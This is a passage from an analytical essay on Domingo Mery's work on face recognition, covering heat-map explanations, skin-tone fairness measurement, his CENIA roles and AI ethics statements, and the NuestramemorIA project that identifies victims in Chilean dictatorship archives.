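Mery tested MinPlus on face verification, expression recognition, face detection and the detection of faces wearing medical masks. He compared it with LIME and RISE, two general methods that hide random parts of an image, so five runs on the same face gave five quite different maps. Each run took about three minutes, and Mery estimated that averaging enough runs to get a satisfactory map would take over 30 minutes. MinPlus took four and a half minutes and always gave the same map.

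He judged the verification maps by eye. Only the medical-mask test had a numerical score, which measured how well the bright area matched the detector's box around the face, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Method | Mean score on 20 images |
|---|---:|
| MinPlus | 0.90 |
| RISE with soft round spots | 0.86 |
| RISE | 0.83 |
| LIME, as a heat map | 0.67 |

MinPlus was the best or joint best on 15 of the 20 images, but its margin over RISE with soft spots, a variant Mery made himself, is small. More importantly, the test gives a map a higher score for filling the box, even if the detector didn't use the whole box. If a detector relied on the eyebrows alone, a correct map would show two small patches and score badly. Mery's visual comparison has the same weakness, because he preferred MinPlus to the earlier method partly for covering the relevant area more evenly.

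Even a correct heat map shows only where the important pixels are, not what about them mattered. The nose could be bright because of its shape, its shading or a scar. Stretching every map to the same range hides how strong the evidence was, so a barely accepted pair can have a map as bright as a near-certain one. Darkened faces are also unlike ordinary photographs, so some of the change in the score may come from the image being unusual.

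Later methods address some of this. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2024) maps the areas where two faces differ as well as those where they agree, and proposes a numerical test of these maps for verification. Black-box methods in general are still slow because they run the network many times, as *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) noted.

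A heat map could help a person check a suspected match, but human checking has limits. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) gives its finding in its title. Mery's 2022 tests did not include reviewers making decisions, so they do not show whether his maps would help people catch more errors.

### TrustSkin and the measurement of skin tone

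Measuring fairness across skin tones requires sorting faces by skin tone, which is difficult when the lighting varies. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared two ways of doing this in a study of emotion recognition. A small neural network assigned faces from AffectNet, a large collection of web images, to one of eight categories such as happiness, fear or neutral.

The usual measure is the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), which combines the lightness of the skin, $L^*$, with its position between blue and yellow, $b^*$:

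$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

It ignores the scale from green to red, so it loses some differences in hue. Cabanas and colleagues instead sorted faces by lightness, then added a rule that moves certain brown hues into the dark group even if bright light has made them look paler. They reported that this method sorted faces more reliably. Hue affects the groups only through that rule, so the method still depends mainly on lightness, which changes with the lighting.

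The clearest finding is that only 52 of the 2,864 test images, or 1.8%, fell in the dark group under the new method. The network performed poorly for all groups, with an accuracy of about 40%. Its average recall across the emotions differed between skin tone groups by up to 0.106 with the new method and 0.091 with ITA. Cabanas and colleagues argued that a larger gap can mean better measurement, because putting faces in the wrong groups makes real differences look smaller.

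That is a reasonable argument, but the results give it little support. The recall figures listed for each emotion average 0.50 for the dark group, 0.41 for light and 0.39 for medium. The gap of 0.106 therefore favours darker skin, although the authors describe a trend towards lower recall for that group. They also say that the new grouping shows higher recall for dark skin on most emotions, but in their table it is higher on three of eight. The 52 images average only six or seven per emotion, so a few faces could produce or reverse any of these differences.

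The paper is also inconsistent about remedies. The authors say in the introduction that adding training images to correct the imbalance failed to improve fairness, but they say in the ethics statement that they did not rebalance the data. Their more general point, that a fairness audit is only as good as its group labels, has better support elsewhere. In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025) argued on theoretical grounds that more reliable labels make fairness estimates less biased and less variable.

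## CENIA, public statements on AI and human rights archives, 2016 to 2026

### CENIA and the data institute

While working on fairness and explanation, Mery was a researcher at Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a non-profit centre in Santiago. Four universities founded it: UC, the University of Chile, the Federico Santa María Technical University and Adolfo Ibáñez University. CENIA applied for funding in 2021 with the backing of 12 companies. It began as part of UC and became an independent corporation in 2023. The centre does basic research, builds AI systems for companies and public bodies, and runs training courses. It also started Latam-GPT, an open-source language model for Latin America.

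In its *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023), CENIA claimed that its researchers produced more than 90% of AI research in Chile. If that is roughly right, most of the country's established AI researchers belonged to the centre, so membership alone was no great distinction. But Mery had a larger role than most members. He and CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, were two of the three principal investigators for deep learning for vision and language, one of the centre's five research lines. The Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile lists joint papers by Soto and Mery from 2010 onward.

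Researchers in this line study, among other things, how a neural network can learn more efficiently and apply what it has learned to new tasks. Mery had faced the second problem when he tried his casting detector on a new type of wheel.

His role changed over the next two years, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024) and *Memoria Año 2024* (2025).

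| Year | Principal investigators for vision and language | Mery's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Álvaro Soto, Denis Parra, Domingo Mery | Principal investigator |
| 2023 | Domingo Mery, Felipe Bravo | Principal investigator |
| 2024 | Felipe Bravo, Iván Sipirán | Associate researcher |

ANID, the government agency that funds the centre, still listed Mery as a principal investigator in its December 2024 fact sheet, *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA* (2024). The list was probably out of date. It names the 2023 pair, Mery and Bravo, and puts Sipirán among the young researchers, but CENIA finished its own report three months later.

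In a 2022 news item, CENIA called Mery a "senior researcher", probably loosely, since the agency's sheet has a separate category of senior researchers that does not include him.

The report for 2024 is the latest sign of his affiliation with CENIA. His biography in *An interdisciplinary team dedicated to preserving memory*, from NuestramemorIA, the archive project he works on in 2026, lists only UC and the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data. Mery may have left CENIA, although short biographies are often incomplete. Juan Reutter, a UC computer scientist who also works on the archive project, directs the Millennium Institute.

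### Columns, papers and an interview

Mery wrote about biometrics for the press long before he joined CENIA. In December 2004 *El Mercurio*, one of Chile's main newspapers, published his piece on fingerprint identification. It published two more in its supplements: "Un área en constante aprendizaje" ("A field that is always learning") on 23 March 2016, in a supplement on biometrics, and "Biometría vs. ficción" ("Biometrics versus fiction") on 23 May 2017, in one on video surveillance and access control. On 6 September 2019 the newspaper *La Tercera* published his column on whether facial recognition is good or bad.

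Mery took up ethics the same year in *Face Analysis: State of the Art and Ethical Challenges* (2019), a single-author workshop paper at PSIVT, the conference he had earlier helped to run.

Mery made his clearest public statement on the ethics of AI in "The dilemma of artificial faces", a television report that CNN Chile broadcast on 26 April 2022 in its programme *Futuro 360*. The journalists showed people a photograph of a real face and a computer-generated one, and asked them which was fake and which person they trusted more. Mery explained how generative adversarial networks learn from large collections of photographs to produce new faces. He had also tried using these networks to simulate flaws in castings.

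According to CENIA, Mery most stressed how people would use the technology. He said that engineers who learn these techniques should also study ethics, so that their later work helps people and does no harm. Studying ethics could make engineers think harder about what they build, but an engineer who builds a face generator seldom controls how others use it.

He returned to the subject in "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence", a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. His co-authors were Jocelyn Dunstan, a UC computer scientist who works on language, and Gabriela Arriagada-Bruneau, who had been in CENIA's research line on human-centred AI. The year and authors come from NuestramemorIA's *Published Research*. The article's entry on NuestramemorIA's Spanish site is dated 16 July 2026, but that is the day the entry was posted, since Mery's 2024 paper on historical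 documents has the same date there.

### When face recognition works too well

Critics of face recognition in Latin America object partly to its mistakes. Vladimir Garay (2019) of Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that defends human rights in digital settings, reported that police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at the main bus terminal in Buenos Aires because the city's face recognition system had identified him as a robber. He spent six days in custody for a crime he had not committed.

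But rights groups object to face recognition even when it makes no mistakes. Artículo 19 (2021), a free-expression group, argued that most uses are illegitimate and interfere disproportionately with privacy, equality and the freedoms of expression, association and peaceful assembly. It said that the technology raises more than ethical concerns because it directly affects human rights. Venturini and Garay (2021) called face recognition "a perverse technology" in the subtitle of *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, a report for the Al Sur coalition of digital rights groups.

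Artículo 19 added that the technology is unnecessary because it is inaccurate, with false results in up to 80% of cases. That figure seems to come from a study of police trials in London and probably refers to the share of alerts that were wrong, which can be high even when the false match rate is low. Better accuracy weakens this argument but not the one about proportionality, which it may even strengthen.

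In *La advertencia de experto sobre reconocimiento facial en el transporte*, an article for the Chilean news outlet *The Clinic*, Mardones quoted Claudio Álvarez, an engineering academic, who warned that face recognition for paying fares could easily become a tool of social control. A payment system has to recognise passengers reliably to charge the right people. A system that does this can also record where each passenger goes, and anyone with access to those records could look up who travelled to a protest. A less accurate system would be worse at both charging passengers and tracking them.

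Mery does not answer this objection in his quoted remarks from 2022 to 2026. His research on fairer thresholds deals with the risk of false matches, and his heat maps may help people understand a match, but neither addresses whether anyone should run the search. Ethics training is more relevant, since an engineer could refuse to build a surveillance system, but it leaves the decision to individual engineers, while the rights groups want limits on governments and companies. If he has a fuller answer, it is most likely in the 2019 and 2026 papers on ethics.

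### NuestramemorIA

Mery has since used face recognition in NuestramemorIA, a project that applies AI to records of human rights violations under the Chilean dictatorship of 1973 to 1990. The name combines *nuestra memoria*, "our memory", with IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. UC and Alberto Hurtado University run the project with money from ANID. The team includes historians, a sociologist and a specialist in transitional justice, the legal and political process of dealing with past abuses.

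Dunstan directs NuestramemorIA, and Hugo Rojas, who works on human rights, is her deputy. The project lists Mery as principal investigator for computer vision. The Chilean broadcaster 24 Horas has called him co-director with Dunstan, but the project's own description is safer to rely on.

The records are scattered across institutions and often in poor condition. Researchers have to turn scans and recordings into text, then work out which documents refer to the same people and events. *Automatic knowledge-graph creation from historical documents* (Díaz, Dunstan and colleagues, 2024), which Mery co-wrote with seven others, is an early paper on linking documents in this way. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network, for example by linking a person to a detention centre and the centre to a military unit, so a historian can follow the links from one document to another. In 2026 Mery co-wrote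 an article with Rojas, Dunstan and two others on using AI with court records.

Mery works mainly on the project's images and sound. In October 2025 he and Cristóbal Vásquez, a master's graduate from the project, presented their work on faces in historical archives to the International Red Cross and the Universidad Iberoamericana, according to NuestramemorIA's *Presentation in Mexico* (2025). By June 2026 he was showing preliminary results on reading low-quality documents, transcribing old audio and recognising victims in documentary footage. The team also maps the routes between places of detention and disappearance.

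### Keeping the archives on local servers

Mery's most definite opinions of 2026 are about who should hold the data. At a seminar at the Catholic University of Uruguay in June, he argued for local infrastructure and open-source models that protect sensitive data, and for "avoiding dependence on external cloud services" (NuestramemorIA's *Technological Sovereignty and Memory* (2026)). A commercial cloud service would process testimonies about torture or disappearance on a company's computers, often in another country, while an open-source model can run on the project's own machines.

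The team trains its own models on speech from the dictatorship, using recordings supplied by the Chilean station Radio Cooperativa and UC's School of Arts. At a workshop in August, Mery gave a second reason for doing so, which was that commercial models "perform very poorly in this type of task". NuestramemorIA's *Challenges Posed by Indigenous Datasets for Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) quotes the remark but includes no test results from the talk. The claim is plausible for worn recordings of Chilean speech from fifty years ago, but commercial models improve quickly, so privacy is likely to remain a reason to avoid them after their quality has caught up.

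He also said that the team had spent heavily on servers because the partner organisations had trusted it to keep their archives secure. The partners include the Museum of Memory and Human Rights and the foundation that keeps the archive of the Vicaría de la Solidaridad, the Catholic Church body that documented abuses during the dictatorship.

This is the closest Mery comes to the concerns of the rights groups. Local servers reduce the risk that outsiders will obtain the data, but the team must still decide which searches it should run and what to do when it recognises someone who is alive and does not want to be found. A person photographed at 20 in 1973 would be about 73 now. However, searching a closed archive for victims, with the agreement of the organisations that hold it, is very different from scanning passers-by, and Artículo 19 objected to most uses of face recognition, not all.

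The same approach is now spreading beyond Chile through Memorias del Sur, a project to build a shared repository for archives of the dictatorships in Uruguay and neighbouring countries. Mery and three colleagues are part of the project. Uruguay's research agency has funded it for five years, and the team plans to do all the processing locally (NuestramemorIA's *Memories of the South* (2026)).

### Three thousand photographs

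At a UC seminar, which the project reported on 8 September 2026, Mery explained how it uses face identification with historical images. The computer detects the faces in a photograph and compares each one with about 3,000 photographs in the project's database. The researchers then look at the pairs with "reasonably high similarity scores".

The search has worked very well for people with many photographs in the database, such as the singer Víctor Jara and President Salvador Allende (NuestramemorIA's *Successful International Seminar on “Sites of Memory, Archives, and the Digital Humanities”* (2026)). More photographs give more chances of a good comparison, because a face in profile may score low against a frontal portrait but high against another profile.

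Facial recognition is least needed for famous people, since almost any Chilean historian would know Allende's face. It is harder to identify people who were never famous and who may have left behind only an identity card or a family snapshot. Success with Allende shows that the method can work on images from the period, but is weak evidence of how often the method would find an unknown prisoner in the background of a newsreel.

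NuestramemorIA's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Chile's Historical Memory* reports more than 30 positive identifications through face recognition. It doesn't explain how they were confirmed, how many different people they cover or how many searches failed. Thirty identifications would be an excellent result from 40 searches but a low success rate from 10,000. The total therefore can't measure accuracy, although even a few identifications could matter greatly to the families concerned.

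(The project does give an accuracy figure for a different tool. It reports 95% for a search system that it tried on the case of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister whom the dictatorship's secret police assassinated in Washington in 1976. This has nothing to do with recognising faces.)

### Why historians have to check the matches

A made-up example shows how quickly false matches add up. Suppose that the computer finds 1,000 faces in a collection of film footage and compares each with 3,000 photographs. Suppose also that its false match rate is one in 10,000. Nearly all of the 3 million comparisons will be between different people, so the expected number of false matches is about

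$$1{,}000 \times 3{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 300$$

Now suppose that 50 of the faces belong to people in the database, and that the computer finds one correct match for each. The researchers would have 350 matches to check, and only one in seven would be right. These numbers are hypothetical, as Mery gave neither a threshold nor a false match rate for the project's system.

With a stricter threshold, set for a false match rate of one in a million, the same search would produce only about three false matches. But a faded or blurred photograph tends to score lower even against another picture of the same person, so the stricter threshold would also miss some real victims.

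Keeping only the best match for each face would work well for taking attendance in a classroom, where nearly everyone is on the class list. It helps less here because most people in a street scene from 1973 are probably not in a database of 3,000 photographs, but each of them would still have a best match.

Errors also affect people with many photographs, such as Allende. The photographs make him easy to find, but they also make it more likely that a stranger will be mistaken for him. If one person had 100 pictures in the database, every stranger's face would have 100 chances to match that person wrongly. With a false match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, the 1,000 faces in the example would produce about ten false matches.

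A false match could mislead a family about where a missing relative was last alive, or put a false lead into a court case. At the September seminar, Dunstan said of the project's methods that "if they aren't validated, they're useless". Looking at the two faces again is not enough to confirm a match, because the pairs that reach a historian already look alike. Someone also has to compare the match with other evidence, such as the date and place of the picture, the names in a caption or the memories of people who were there.

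The project's other tools could supply some of this evidence. Mery supervises the doctoral student Guillermo Peralta, who is building a system to search the archives' text, photographs, audio and video together. The Museum of Memory and Human Rights chose the thesis from 30 entries as one of the winners of its 2026 competition. Mery accepted the prize on Peralta's behalf and described the aim as a network "where everything is triangulated and connected" (NuestramemorIA's *Guillermo Peralta Wins an Award in the Museum of Memory's 2026 Thesis Competition* (2026)).

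Such a network could reduce false matches before anyone looks at a face. If documents showed that only 30 people in the database could have been at the place in the footage, and each had one photograph, the computer would make 30,000 comparisons instead of 3 million. The expected number of false matches in the example would fall from 300 to three, with no change to the threshold. But this depends on the documents being accurate and complete, because the search would leave out any prisoner whom the authorities never recorded.

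### A match that DNA confirmed

Another of the project's searches had a much stronger check. Thousands of Chilean families lost children to illegal adoptions, many of them during the dictatorship. The foundation Nos Buscamos ("We are looking for each other") has gathered more than 7,000 testimonies from relatives and adoptees, which volunteers had been comparing by hand. Isabella Cherubini, a master's student on the project, estimated that there were about 11 million possible pairings.

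Her system compares written testimonies, not faces. Open-source language models extract details such as dates, hospitals, districts and names from each testimony, which may be in Spanish, English, German or Swedish. A formula then scores each pair of testimonies, based partly on how close the hospitals are to each other. It gives more weight to rare words, since a shared unusual name is better evidence than a shared "hospital". The system found a probable mother and daughter, and a DNA test confirmed they were related (24 Horas' *IA creada en la UC logra reunir a madre e hija separadas* (2026)).

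Much as in the face search, the computer reduced millions of possible pairs to a few worth investigating. But the mother and daughter were alive to take a test, and its result did not depend on the testimonies. A face in an old photograph usually can't be tested this way, so its identification can be no more reliable than the other records that support it.
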